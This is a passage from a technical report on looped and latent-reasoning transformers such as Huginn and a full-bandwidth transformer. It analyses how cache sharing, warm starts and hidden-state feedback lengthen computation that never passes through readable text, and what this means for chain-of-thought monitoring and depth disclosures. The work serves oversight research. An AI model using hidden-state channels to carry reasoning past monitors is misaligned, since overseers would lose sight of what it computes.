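Looping leaves this pattern intact. If the prelude, core and coda have $L_P$, $L_R$ and $L_C$ layers and the core runs $r$ times, the same argument gives

$$O\big((L_P + rL_R + L_C)(\log T + \log D)\big)$$

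So depth grows in proportion to the loop count, and a longer text barely changes it, provided each iteration keeps its own cache entries.

In a continuous-thought model, a path can also go back down, from the top layer of one pass to the bottom layer of the next. With $T_{\text{cot}}$ latent thoughts, the bound becomes

$$O\big(L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)\big)$$

This assumes that the thoughts don't count as interpretable bottlenecks.

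The added depth comes more from returning to lower layers than from recurrence itself. In an older kind of recurrent network, each layer passes a state to the same layer at the next token. A path can then move sideways once per token and up once per layer, so its length grows with $L + T$, or about 1,024 moves for 24 layers and 1,000 tokens. If the path can return to the bottom layer after every token, it can go through all 24 layers each time, for a total of 24,000 layer passes.

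A model that stores hidden states in a lasting memory and reads them back in later conversations has no depth bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$. Each stored item may build on earlier ones, so the path can keep growing as long as the model stays in use.

### How a shared cache lets hidden work continue across tokens

If each of 32 iterations keeps its own cache entries, Huginn's four core layers need as much cache memory as 128 ordinary layers. Geiping and colleagues therefore tested a version with a fixed number of cache slots per token, $k$, in which iteration $i$ reads and writes slot $i \bmod k$. With 16 slots, for example, iteration 17 overwrites what iteration 1 stored.

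This saves memory, but it also opens a way down. Suppose the model runs 32 iterations on each of three successive tokens, A, B and C:

1. When the model has finished with A, slot 1 holds keys and values from iteration 17.
2. The model outputs B and begins to process it. In iteration 1, it reads A's slot 1 and so receives a result that took 17 iterations to produce.
3. The model builds on that result for another 16 iterations, then stores the outcome in B's slot 1 during iteration 17.
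4. In its first iteration on C, the model reads B's slot 1 and receives a result with 33 iterations behind it.

Every further token adds 16 iterations, or 64 layers, to the path. The path runs through the cache and bypasses the text, so it keeps growing even though no token gets more than 32 iterations and the model writes text the whole time. After 100 generated tokens, it is $132 + 99 \times 64 = 6{,}468$ layers long, which gives an NLS depth of about 524,000. With separate cache entries, the NLS depth would stay at 10,700. Sheffield and colleagues also conclude that depth in this variant grows linearly with the number of tokens.

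Fewer slots make the effect larger. With four, only the results of iterations 29 to 32 survive, so the first iteration on a new token reads the result of the 29th iteration on the previous token, and each token adds 112 layers. This count doesn't depend on the content of the text, so even printing dots would add serial depth, which it doesn't do in an ordinary transformer.

Geiping and colleagues describe two more changes that can have similar effects. One lets the model stop iterating early on easy tokens, which leaves gaps in the cache. If an earlier token stopped at iteration 10, the model reads that token's iteration 10 entry when it runs iteration 20 on a new token. As long as the model does this only to fill gaps, no iteration can use a result from a later iteration. But if the software always read the deepest entry available, the first iteration on a new token could use the last result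 from the earlier one, and the path of sequential steps would again grow with the text.

The other change is a warm start, which begins the loop from the previous token's final state instead of random noise. The path then goes through the full loop on every token, adding 128 layers each time.

An operator can make any of these changes without new training and might see no reason to avoid them. On MTBench, a test of conversational ability, Huginn scored 5.63 with its standard cache and 5.86 with four slots. The depth can change from a fixed number to one that grows with every token while the weights, the loop count and the apparent quality stay the same. A depth figure for a looped model therefore means little unless the developer also discloses how the cache works and whether the figure covers one token or a whole response. OpenAI's chief scientist disclosed neither in the statement about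 Astra's depth.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

In Huginn, feedback from one token to the next is an optional extra. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, made it part of the design. Their model writes ordinary text, but at each step it also feeds its last hidden state back in. If $e_t$ is the embedding of the newest token and $h_{t-1}$ the top-layer state that produced it, the next input is

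$$W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

The matrices $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned, $\sigma$ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each entry gets through. The model's vocabulary has 100,352 tokens, so a token can carry at most 17 bits from one step to the next. The hidden state passed along with it has 1,536 numbers.

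The extra computation is less than 1% of a forward pass, because the model has already computed the state and only needs two more matrix multiplications. The main obstacle was training. Ordinary transformers can train on all positions of a text at once because no position needs another's top-layer output. Feedback creates that dependency, so earlier designs of this kind had to train token by token. Wang and colleagues avoid this by running the whole text through the model two or three times. Each run uses the hidden states from the run before, shifted by one position.

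Their 1-billion-parameter model has 24 layers. In 20 of them attention covers the latest 2,048 tokens, and in the other four it covers the full context of 8,192. Applying the NLS formula to each kind of layer gives

$$20 \times 72 + 4 \times 74 = 1{,}736$$

for one forward pass. Since every generated token starts from the top-layer state of the one before, each adds about that much again. An answer of 420 tokens has a depth of about 730,000, more than 40 times the highest figure for an open-weight model that reasons in text.

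Wang and colleagues write that latent feedback does not increase the asymptotic serial depth of generation. They are counting total depth, which is the same in both designs because an ordinary transformer that writes $T$ tokens also runs about $T \times L$ layers in sequence. In the ordinary model, however, the path has to go through a readable token after every $L$ layers, while in theirs it can continue through the hidden state. They acknowledge that their method makes chains of thought harder to monitor and suggest tools that read the hidden states directly.

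They also describe related designs that return the state from a late middle layer to an early middle layer. These add less depth per token because the path repeats only the layers in between. In all the designs in this section, the added depth depends on how many layers a path can go through again and how often it can do so.

| Design | What lengthens the path | Layers added | NLS depth added |
|---|---|---|---|
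| Huginn, separate cache entries | One more iteration on every token | 4 | 324 |
| Coconut on GPT-2 small | One more latent thought | 12 | 804 |
| Full-bandwidth transformer, 1B | One more generated token | 24 | 1,736 |
| Huginn, 16 shared slots | One more generated token | 64 | 5,184 |
| Huginn, warm start | One more generated token | 128 | 10,368 |

### Why a long path may go unused

These numbers describe where information could go. A model sends useful information along a path only if it learned to do so in training, or if skills it learned for another purpose happen to carry over.

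Huginn had no opportunity to learn to reason through a shared cache, because during training every iteration read entries from the same iteration at earlier tokens, and every loop started from noise. Its text remains coherent when iterations share cache slots because the same matrices produce the keys and values in every iteration, so an entry from iteration 17 is much like one from iteration 1. That coherence doesn't mean that the model continues a calculation from one token to the next.

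The warm start reduced the average number of iterations before the output settled by one or two, so the model does benefit from the previous token's state. But this saving is small compared with the 32 iterations the path makes available. Geiping and colleagues also found that Huginn follows similar trajectories from different starting states. A loop that tends to lose information about its starting state is a poor channel for passing on intermediate results, although it might still preserve some.

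The full-bandwidth transformer trained with feedback only over short distances. In one of the main training schedules, 75% of the batches used a single run through the text and therefore no feedback, 22% used two runs, and 3% used three. With three runs, a hidden state can influence inputs up to two tokens later through the feedback channel. The training did not directly reward the model for continuing a hidden calculation over hundreds of tokens.

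An experiment by Wang and colleagues helps show how much of the path the model uses. They took four answers to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to rebuild the model's cache from the finished text. Doing this exactly means repeating the whole generation, one token after another. Instead, they ran the complete text through the model a few times, processing all the tokens in parallel as in training. Three runs reproduced the stored keys and values with an error of about 1.2%, and the model's top choice for the next token matched at 99.88% of positions. More runs, up to 32, barely helped. Even a run that used the recorded hidden states had an error of about 1%, so most of the remaining error was probably due to rounding.

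The original generation had about 10,000 layers in sequence, and the three parallel runs had 72. If the model had relied on passing hidden results from step to step over long stretches, three runs should not have been enough to recover them. On these problems, almost all the information that mattered over longer distances seems to have passed through the text and ordinary attention.

This is encouraging, but it covers four answers from one small model. It doesn't lower the model's official NLS depth, because that would require a shallower circuit that matches the model on every input. Reinforcement learning on complete answers might reward much longer hidden calculations, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

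The feedback channel carries useful information. After instruction tuning, the model trained on 200 billion tokens solved 64.5% of GSM8K problems without feedback and 67.9% with it, using the same weights. Before that tuning, feedback often shortened the written reasoning, as expected if some of the reasoning had moved into the hidden state. This shortening was weaker after the model trained on examples of fully written reasoning. So even a short hidden path can replace some of the text that a monitor would otherwise read.

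### Which loop count should a depth figure use?

Huginn's depth depends on its loop count, which users can change without retraining. Sheffield and colleagues consider the maximum depth used in practice the most important figure. They say the rough distribution of depths would also be informative, as would the greatest depth that is readily feasible and still performs well.

The average iteration count would be misleading for a model with separate cache entries. Suppose Huginn ran 8 iterations on 99% of tokens and 64 on the other 1%. The average would be below 9, and the depth at 8 iterations is only about 2,900. But the model could do hidden work to a depth of 21,100 on the tokens that get 64 iterations. If it stops early on easy tokens, these are likely to be the tokens that need the most computation.

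The distribution of loop counts shows how often a model reaches that depth, but it depends on what people ask. In one experiment, Geiping and colleagues stopped the loop once another iteration barely changed the predicted probabilities. Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more iterations on average than questions about high-school mathematics. A developer who measured loop counts only on mathematics could therefore underestimate them for other uses.

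If hidden results can pass from token to token, a developer would have to give the maximum for a whole response as well as for a single token. Under a warm start, for example, the length of the hidden path depends on the total number of iterations across all generated tokens. A response of 1,000 tokens at 8 iterations each would therefore have a longer hidden path than one of 100 tokens at 64 iterations each.

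The greatest depth that still performs well matters most for models that anyone can download. A company can limit the number of iterations when it runs its own model, but not once the weights are public. Geiping and colleagues tested Huginn at 64 iterations and ran it for 128, a depth of about 42,000, to see where its states settled. Running that many iterations is easy but may not improve the results. For open weights, a cautious developer would report depth at the highest iteration count that still improves results on any relevant task, even if the recommended setting is much lower.

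## What can extra iterations compute in principle?

A depth bound limits how many operations a model can perform in sequence, but the bound alone doesn't show which problems the model can solve within that limit. Complexity theory provides part of the answer. It groups problems into classes by how fast the resources needed to solve them grow with input length, $n$.

### Circuit classes

Most of the relevant classes describe circuits in which the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. Many of the gates in these circuits can take any number of inputs, whereas the gates counted in opaque serial depth take at most two. A threshold gate, for example, outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1, so it can process a million inputs in one step.

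| Class | What it allows | Example of a problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{AC}^0$ | Constant depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates | Does the input contain a 1? |
| $\mathsf{TC}^0$ | Constant depth, with threshold gates as well | Are most of the input bits 1? |
| $\mathsf{NC}^1$ | Depth proportional to $\log n$, with two-input gates | Where do five objects end up after $n$ rearrangements? |
| $\mathsf{TC}^1$ | Depth proportional to $\log n$, with threshold gates | Does a path lead from one point of a network to another? |
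| $\mathsf{P}$ | Any computation whose running time is at most a fixed power of $n$ | What does a given logic circuit output? |

Each class contains the ones above it. More generally, $\mathsf{TC}^k$ allows depth proportional to $(\log n)^k$. The last example in the table is P-complete, so a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in $\mathsf{P}$. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved even that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{P}$. Most claims below about what a model cannot do therefore depend on unproven conjectures.

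### Why a fixed number of layers stays shallow

A transformer layer mostly computes weighted sums over the tokens. Threshold gates can compute such a sum in a constant number of levels, regardless of the text's length $n$, as long as each number has only about $\log n$ bits. A model with 40 layers therefore corresponds to a circuit 40 times as deep as the circuit for one layer, and this depth doesn't grow with the input. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without CoT in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. A summary in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) places them in the smaller class $\mathsf{AC}^0$ if the number of bits is also fixed.

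Looping removes this fixed limit because depth grows in proportion to the loop count. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) also shows this for circuits of this kind. A model whose loop count grows with $\log n$ therefore stays within $\mathsf{TC}^1$, but may no longer be in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. This loop count grows very slowly, since doubling the input length adds only one iteration.

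Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that this small increase is enough for two problems that are probably beyond any fixed depth. One is recognizing regular languages, which includes tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements. A looped transformer can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then pair up the results, and so on. Their construction repeats a block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times and ends with nine more layers. The other problem is determining whether a path connects two points in a network.

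Widening a model is a poor substitute for extra iterations, since Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth model stays in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ even if its width grows as a power of $n$. Writing about $\log n$ tokens of reasoning does not help either. With a fixed vocabulary, the number of different texts of that length is only a power of $n$, so a shallow circuit can check all of them at once. Longer chains of thought help, and a chain whose length grows as a power of $n$ can solve every problem in $\mathsf{P}$.

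These results concern inputs of unlimited length. Any real model has a limited context, and a fixed number of layers may be enough for every input that fits in that context.

### Sixty-four hops in six iterations

Pointer chasing shows how a few iterations can replace many written steps. Each cell in a list points to another cell, and the task is to start at one cell and follow the pointers a given number of times. A person would normally write down every cell, so 64 hops would take 64 written steps.

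A looped model can instead work on all the cells at once. Let $J_0(i)$ be the cell that cell $i$ points to. In each iteration, every cell looks up the jump stored at its current destination and joins the two jumps together:

$$J_{t+1}(i) = J_t(J_t(i))$$

With eight cells, the first two iterations give:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 hop (given) | 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
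| After 2 hops (iteration 1) | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| After 4 hops (iteration 2) | 7 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The two-hop jump from cell 1 leads to cell 6, and the one from cell 6 leads to cell 7, so cell 7 is four hops from cell 1. Each iteration doubles the distance, so the sixth gives $2^6 = 64$ hops.

The method works because the pointers are known from the start and two jumps in a row can be combined into one. For a list of 64 cells, it makes $6 \times 64 = 384$ look-ups, compared with 64 for the step-by-step method, but a transformer can make each batch of 64 look-ups in parallel.

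*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result for p-hop induction, a task in which the model repeatedly jumps back to an earlier occurrence of a letter. One layer can make $p$ jumps when looped $\lfloor \log_2 p \rfloor + 2$ times, so 64 jumps take eight loops. Small models can also learn the task. A single layer looped six times made 32 jumps with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 49.0% for the same layer used once. These results don't establish how much looping helps language models on ordinary benchmarks, which has to be tested empirically.

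Merrill and Sabharwal's method for networks also uses doubling. After iteration $t$, the model has recorded whether a path of at most $2^t$ links connects each pair of points. It finds longer paths by joining recorded paths that meet. By their count, an ordinary transformer with 32 layers could do this for a network of 128 points, and one with 80 layers for a network of 2.1 billion.

Those figures don't include the $n^3$ blank tokens that the construction needs to hold its intermediate results for $n$ points. For 128 points, that is already 2.1 million tokens, so an 80-layer model would run out of context long before it ran out of depth. The construction also uses some attention heads that can attend to later tokens, which Huginn doesn't have.

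### A loop can imitate a written chain of thought

Doubling works only for problems with a suitable structure, but loops can also follow an ordinary chain of thought one step at a time. Saunshi and colleagues proved that for any transformer with $L$ layers that writes $m$ tokens of reasoning, there is a looped transformer that gives the same output after $m$ loops. The theorem makes several assumptions:

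- The original model always picks its most probable token, so its reasoning involves no chance.
- The looped block has slightly more than $L$ layers, by a constant number, and a constant number of extra attention heads.
- Its hidden states are wider, by an amount that depends on the logarithm of the total text length.
- The input ends with $m$ dummy tokens, which serve as blank spaces for the hidden reasoning.

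In its first loop, the block computes the first token the original model would have written. Small neural networks inside the block perform the readout by picking the winning token and turning it back into an embedding. Attention then moves that embedding one position to the right, into the first blank space. A counter tracks the loop number and prevents the model from overwriting spaces it has already filled. The second loop reads the first hidden token and fills the second space, and so on.

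The looped model does the same reasoning as the original without writing any of it as text. The original's opaque serial depth resets with each written token, while the looped model's accumulates across all $m$ loops.

Huginn's core has four layers, so the theorem would cover only an original model with fewer than four. Huginn also gets no dummy tokens unless someone adds them to the prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't show that Huginn can hide 32 steps of every model's reasoning in its 32 iterations.

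*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the model still writes tokens but does several steps between them. The model imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. With three loops per token, it might write the machine's state after steps 6, 9 and 12, but not after the steps in between. Each iteration reads only cache entries from the same iteration, as in Huginn's standard cache.

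A loop count of $L$ makes the text $L$ times shorter without changing the number of serial steps or the total cache size. The simulated machine's memory use limits how large $L$ can be. Zhou and Lu conjecture that the length of a real model's chain of thought may likewise fail to measure its serial computation, but they ran no experiments. Their construction starts with the input already arranged in the cache in a special order, and they don't show that a model could produce that order by reading a prompt.

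### Parallel work against random choices

If loops can imitate written reasoning, they might seem to be at least as powerful in every respect. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, find an advantage on each side. They treat a calculation as a graph in which each node is one operation. Take the expression

$$(1+2)\times(3+4) + (5+6)\times(7+8)$$

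An arithmetic expression might have four inner additions, two multiplications of their sums, and a final operation that combines the products. The additions don't depend on each other, and neither do the multiplications, so the longest chain of dependent operations has length three. A chain of thought that writes one result at a time needs seven steps, one for each operation in the computation graph. A looped or continuous-thought model can do independent operations together, so it needs three iterations, the depth of the graph.

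Xu and Sato generalize this result. With about $(\log n)^k$ iterations, latent thought can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^k$. With the same number of written steps, a chain of thought stays within $\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$, because a constant-depth circuit can handle each run of $\log n$ tokens by checking every possible text. If the two classes differ, latent thought can solve more problems than a chain of thought in the same number of steps.

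This requires a wider model. In the construction for general graphs, the number of parameters grows with the number of operations, and each input length may need its own model. An iteration also does more computation than a written step, because the looped model updates every position each time. Xu and Sato argue that counting steps is still a fair way to compare waiting times, because modern hardware handles parallel work efficiently.

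They also trained small models on tasks of this kind. When the task was to combine 64 elements of a mathematical group, a looped model's accuracy rose from 0.8% with four loops to 100% with six, the number expected if the model combines elements in pairs. Written reasoning had 0.8% accuracy with 16 steps and 100% with 32. The advantage of looping was less clear for edit distance, which measures how much editing it takes to turn one string into another. Accuracy on that task was 90.7% with eight loops and 94.8% with 64 written steps.

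The advantage of written reasoning comes from sampling. A model that picks each token at random according to its probabilities can use those choices as the coin flips of a randomized algorithm. For example, such an algorithm can estimate how many true-or-false settings satisfy a logical formula made of alternatives, such as "A and B, or C and not D", by drawing samples and averaging the results. Latent thought, as Xu and Sato define it, involves no randomness until the model outputs a token, so it can't run such an algorithm internally. The theorem of Saunshi and colleagues doesn't contradict this, since it covers only chains of thought without sampling.

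This second result is less secure because it assumes that some counting problems have an efficient randomized approximation but no efficient deterministic one. Many complexity theorists expect that efficient deterministic algorithms can replace efficient randomized ones in general. If they are right, the assumption is false. Real looped models may also have a source of randomness, such as Huginn's random starting state, though Huginn's training discourages its output from depending on that state.

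### A whole search in one latent thought

For continuous-thought models, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, give an explicit construction with only two layers. The task is to decide which of two nodes in a directed graph can be reached from a starting node. Consider a graph with seven nodes and these links:

- S → A and S → B
- A → C
- B → D
- D → E
- F → C

The question is whether E or F can be reached from S. A written chain of thought has to follow one branch. If it goes from S to A to C, it reaches a dead end and has to go back.

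In the construction, a latent thought holds all the nodes found so far. If $V_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ links of the start and $u_v$ is the embedding of node $v$, then thought number $c$ is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

The embeddings are orthogonal, so the model can still check whether a particular node is in their sum. The square root keeps the thought vector's length at 1.

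| Thought | Nodes it holds | Weight of each node |
|---|---|---|
| Start | S | 1 |
| 1 | S, A, B | 0.58 |
| 2 | S, A, B, C, D | 0.45 |
| 3 | S, A, B, C, D, E | 0.41 |

The first layer copies the two ends of each link onto a marker token for that link. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link that starts at a node it already holds, and adds the node at the other end. When thought 1 holds S, A and B, it adds C through the link from A and D through the link from B. The neural network after the attention step then deletes very small weights, which are noise, and makes the rest equal. After the last thought, an answer token compares the weights of the two candidates. E has a weight of 0.41 and F has none, so the model answers E.

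This takes as many thoughts as there are steps in the longest of the shortest routes between nodes in the graph, however many branches there are. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer with written reasoning takes a number of steps proportional to $n^2$. But nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many, and Zhu and colleagues list the question as open.

Doubling can be faster still. If 64 nodes form a single line, the latent thoughts need 63 steps to get from one end to the other, while doubling needs six iterations. Doubling can join long paths together because it records which nodes can be reached from every node ($n^2$ facts), while a latent thought records only which nodes can be reached from S ($n$ facts).

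### How many reasoning steps fit into 32 iterations?

These constructions do not establish a fixed number of written steps that each iteration can replace. If each of Huginn's 32 iterations doubled the length of a known jump, starting from a one-hop jump, the final jump would cover $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, hops. If each iteration replaced one written step, the 32 iterations would replace 32 steps. If each operation took ten iterations, the model would complete three operations.

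The length of a written solution does not show how many iterations a model needs. A problem with 64 written steps may need only six iterations if each iteration can merge the steps in pairs, as with pointers. A model that solves it without writing anything has not necessarily done 64 steps in sequence, and an ordinary transformer with enough layers might also solve it. Most computer scientists expect no general shortcut of this kind for P-complete problems. Merrill and Sabharwal note that, if this is right, even $(\log n)^k$ iterations would not be enough, whatever the value of $k$.

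An overseer needs to know how much serial work the best available method for a dangerous task requires. Researchers know this for textbook problems such as finding a path, but nobody has a comparable analysis for planning a cyberattack or deceiving a user. Overseers therefore can't translate a limit on depth directly into a list of tasks the model can't do in its hidden states.

### Memory, precision and training

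The constructions also assume that the model has enough memory for its intermediate results. In the pointer example with 64 cells, naming one cell takes 6 bits. A loop that stores only its current cell needs 6 bits of memory and 64 iterations. A loop that uses doubling finishes in six iterations, but it has to store a jump for every cell, which takes $64 \times 6 = 384$ bits.

Zhang (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, studies what happens when this memory is small. Suppose a loop carries $s$ hidden states of width $d$ from one iteration to the next, with $p$ bits per number. A conventional computer can then simulate $T$ iterations with a workspace proportional to

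$$s\,d\,p + \log n + \log T$$

A computer simulating the loop stores the current states, rereads the input as needed and overwrites the old states with the new ones. Extra iterations require almost no additional memory, only a counter. If the carried state grows only as a power of $\log n$, and a standard conjecture holds, such a loop can't solve P-complete problems even if it runs for a very long time. A chain of thought can solve them because every token it writes adds to its memory.

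This limit doesn't apply in the same way to models that keep a hidden state at every position of the text, such as Huginn, because their memory grows with the length of the input. The limit would matter more for a design that compressed the whole text into a few hidden states.

Width and numerical precision set further limits. The superposition construction needs a width at least proportional to the vocabulary size to keep all the embeddings orthogonal. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but a width of only 768. Zhu and colleagues point out that nearly orthogonal vectors would need less width, but then each node would interfere slightly with the others. As a thought holds more nodes, the weight of each one also shrinks, which makes it harder to distinguish from noise.

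A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them, though results for simple tasks are fairly encouraging. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track rearrangements of five objects. Each doubling of the sequence length required about 4.8 more layers, close to the four that their theory requires for models without shared weights. Doubling the width instead added only about seven tokens to the length a model could handle.

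For latent search, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) explains mathematically how training could produce superposition in a simplified two-layer model. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) reports that ordinary pre-training biases models towards committing to a single token, which makes a superposition collapse. Researchers therefore need to test in each model whether trained latent thoughts behave like a search.

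Language modelling provides little direct supervision of a looped model's hidden steps. Zhou and Lu point out that if the text includes only every $L$-th state, next-token training does not directly supervise the states in between, and they expect this to make long hidden calculations hard to learn. Huginn's intermediate iterations also lack direct supervision, because its training loss is computed only on the final iteration.

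An experiment by Zhang shows how hard it can be to separate a lack of memory from a failure of training. The models had to follow up to eight pointer chains at once through 16 cells, and Zhang varied how many hidden states they carried between iterations. Average accuracy was 4.1% with fewer states than chains, while a model with a state at every cell scored 99.9% on two or more chains. The theorem doesn't explain the failures, because each hidden state had more than enough bits to hold several chains. The models apparently didn't learn to pack several chains into one state. Even with one state for one chain, only six of ten training runs succeeded.

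## How much does each extra iteration improve a trained model, and where does the gain stop?

To measure what each iteration adds, researchers have to separate two effects of looping. Looping makes a model deeper, which should help, but the repeated layers share one set of weights, so the model has less capacity to store what it learns than if each layer had its own.

### The value of an iteration in parameters

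Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, hold depth constant to isolate how much sharing weights hurts a model. Each of their main models runs 20 layers per token: two in the prelude, 16 in the middle and two in the coda. The middle 16 are either all distinct or a block of eight, four or two layers that runs two, four or eight times, respectively. At a given width, all four designs use almost the same amount of computation per token.

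They trained 116 models on educational web pages, with the largest compute budget about 50 times the smallest. They then measured validation loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, and its unit is the nat. They fitted this formula, known as a scaling law, to the results:

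$$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

- $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable.
- $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters in the layers that run once.
- $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number in the repeated block, and $r$ is the loop count.
- $D$ is the number of training tokens.
- $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that set how quickly the loss falls as parameters and data grow.

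The exponent $\varphi$ measures how much repeating a block helps. A value of 1 would mean that running a block four times is as good as having four distinct blocks, and a value of 0 would mean that the three extra runs add nothing. The best fit is 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

Four iterations of a block are therefore worth $4^{0.46} \approx 1.9$ distinct blocks, and eight are worth $8^{0.46} \approx 2.6$. The second iteration adds 0.38 of a block, the fourth 0.23 and the eighth only about 0.15. Applied to the four designs, and ignoring the small matrix that feeds the input back in, this gives:

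| Iterations | Layers in the repeated block | Layers stored | Layers run | Equivalent distinct layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 9.2 |

A looped model with 410 million parameters and four iterations predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. At equal compute, the looped models' loss is 0.05 to 0.08 nats higher than the ordinary model's with four iterations and 0.09 to 0.12 higher with eight. A gap of 0.06 means the looped model typically gives the correct token about 6% less probability. Schwethelm and colleagues also trained one pair of models with roughly 20 times the compute of the largest runs in their main comparison. The four-iteration model's loss was still 0.061 nats higher, so the gap shows no sign of closing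 with scale.

The exponent depends on how developers build and train the loop. To save compute, many developers, including Huginn's, send the training signal back through only the last few iterations. When Schwethelm and colleagues sent it through only the last half, $\varphi$ fell from 0.45 to 0.38, but the loss still improved because the saved compute allowed training on more text. Hyperconnections, which carry two parallel hidden states between iterations and learn how to mix them, raised $\varphi$ to 0.65. Four iterations would then be equivalent to about 2.5 blocks.

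The formula can't be reliably extended to Huginn's 32 iterations, where it would give 4.9 blocks. Schwethelm and colleagues tested at most eight iterations and describe the formula as an approximation that holds only before the gains level off.

### Why the exponent doesn't count reasoning steps

All four designs run 20 layers in sequence, so they allow the same amount of serial computation. The exponent therefore measures what a model loses by sharing weights at constant depth, not what it would gain from more depth. When a block that runs eight times is worth 2.6 blocks, the 2.6 is not a count of reasoning steps.

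Validation loss is also an average over every token in ordinary text, where few tokens depend on a long calculation. A model could get much better at predicting those tokens without changing the average much.

Schwethelm and colleagues tried to fit a separate exponent for each kind of task. For factual knowledge and reading comprehension, the exponents were higher than for validation loss but still below 1. For mathematical word problems and basic reasoning tasks, the differences between designs were no larger than those between repeated training runs. They conclude that the relationship between $\varphi$ and reasoning is unresolved.

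The gain from extra iterations can be very different when a task depends more on depth than on storage. Saunshi and colleagues trained small models on generated arithmetic problems in which results depend on earlier results, up to four levels deep. A one-layer model solved 24.5% of the problems with one iteration, 52.3% with two, 69.9% with four and 73.2% with eight. A model with eight distinct layers also solved 73.2%, so on this task eight iterations of one layer matched eight layers, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.

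### Recalled knowledge and reasoning

Saunshi and colleagues found a similar contrast in language models. They trained a four-layer model, a model that loops four layers six times, and a model with 24 distinct layers, each on 250 billion tokens. The last column shows how much looping narrows the performance gap between the four-layer and 24-layer models.

| Type of test | 4 layers, run once | 4 layers, run 6 times | 24 distinct layers | Gap covered |
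|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from memory | 1.8% | 6.7% | 11.2% | 52% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 13.8% | 26.2% | 33.9% | 61% |
| Mathematical word problems | 9.7% | 24.8% | 29.3% | 77% |
| Basic reasoning tasks | 19.4% | 56.9% | 47.5% | 133% |

Looping helped least with recall, which depends on how many facts the weights can hold. It helped most with the basic reasoning tasks, synthetic puzzles that the model can solve only from information in the prompt. On these puzzles, the looped model beat a model with six times as many layers of weights.

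The percentages can mislead when the gap is small. Running 12 layers twice covered 282% of the gap on word problems, but only because the gap was 2.6 points, from 26.7% for the 12-layer model to 29.3% for the 24-layer one. The difference between recall and reasoning also depends on the design. When only the middle layers repeated, a 12-layer model covered 94% of the gap on recall and 62% on word problems, the reverse of the usual order. Huginn has this kind of layout, with single-use layers at both ends.

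Sharing weights seems to steer training towards more general methods, which would explain the looped model's lead over a model with 24 distinct layers. Extra serial steps can't explain it, because both models run 24 layers in sequence. Saunshi and colleagues tested this by training an ordinary 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed its successive blocks of four layers to resemble each other. Its score on word problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4%, while its ability to predict text hardly changed. Part of the reasoning benefit attributed to looping is therefore available without a loop.

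To measure the effect of depth itself, they trained separate versions of the four-layer model with 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 loops. If $D$ is the total number of layers run, accuracy on each type of test roughly follows

$$\text{accuracy} = a \log D + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Each doubling of depth then adds the same number of points. Going by the scores for one and six loops in the table, a doubling is worth about 14.5 points on basic reasoning and 1.9 on recall. On basic reasoning, loops raised accuracy 1.19 times as steeply as the same depth in distinct layers. The gain per loop still shrinks quickly, since the step from six loops to 12 adds only as much as the step from three to six. Every point on this curve is a different trained model, so it doesn't predict what happens when someone runs one finished model for longer.

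Zhu and colleagues, who developed Ouro, found the same division between storage and use. In their controlled experiments, looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, but looped models were much better at combining stored facts.

The evidence from Huginn is weaker. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, its score rose 11 points, from 38.2% to 49.2%, when the prompt included a relevant fact. Geiping and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has memorized few facts but reasons well about its context. But two ordinary models, Pythia-12b and OLMo-7B-0724, improved slightly more, by 12.6 and 11.6 points.

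### Where Huginn's accuracy levels off

Huginn was trained with many different loop counts, so the same weights can run with any of them. The table gives its accuracy on SciQ (science questions), WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous word refers to) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). Random guessing would score 25%, 50% and 25%, respectively.

| Iterations | SciQ | WinoGrande | MMLU |
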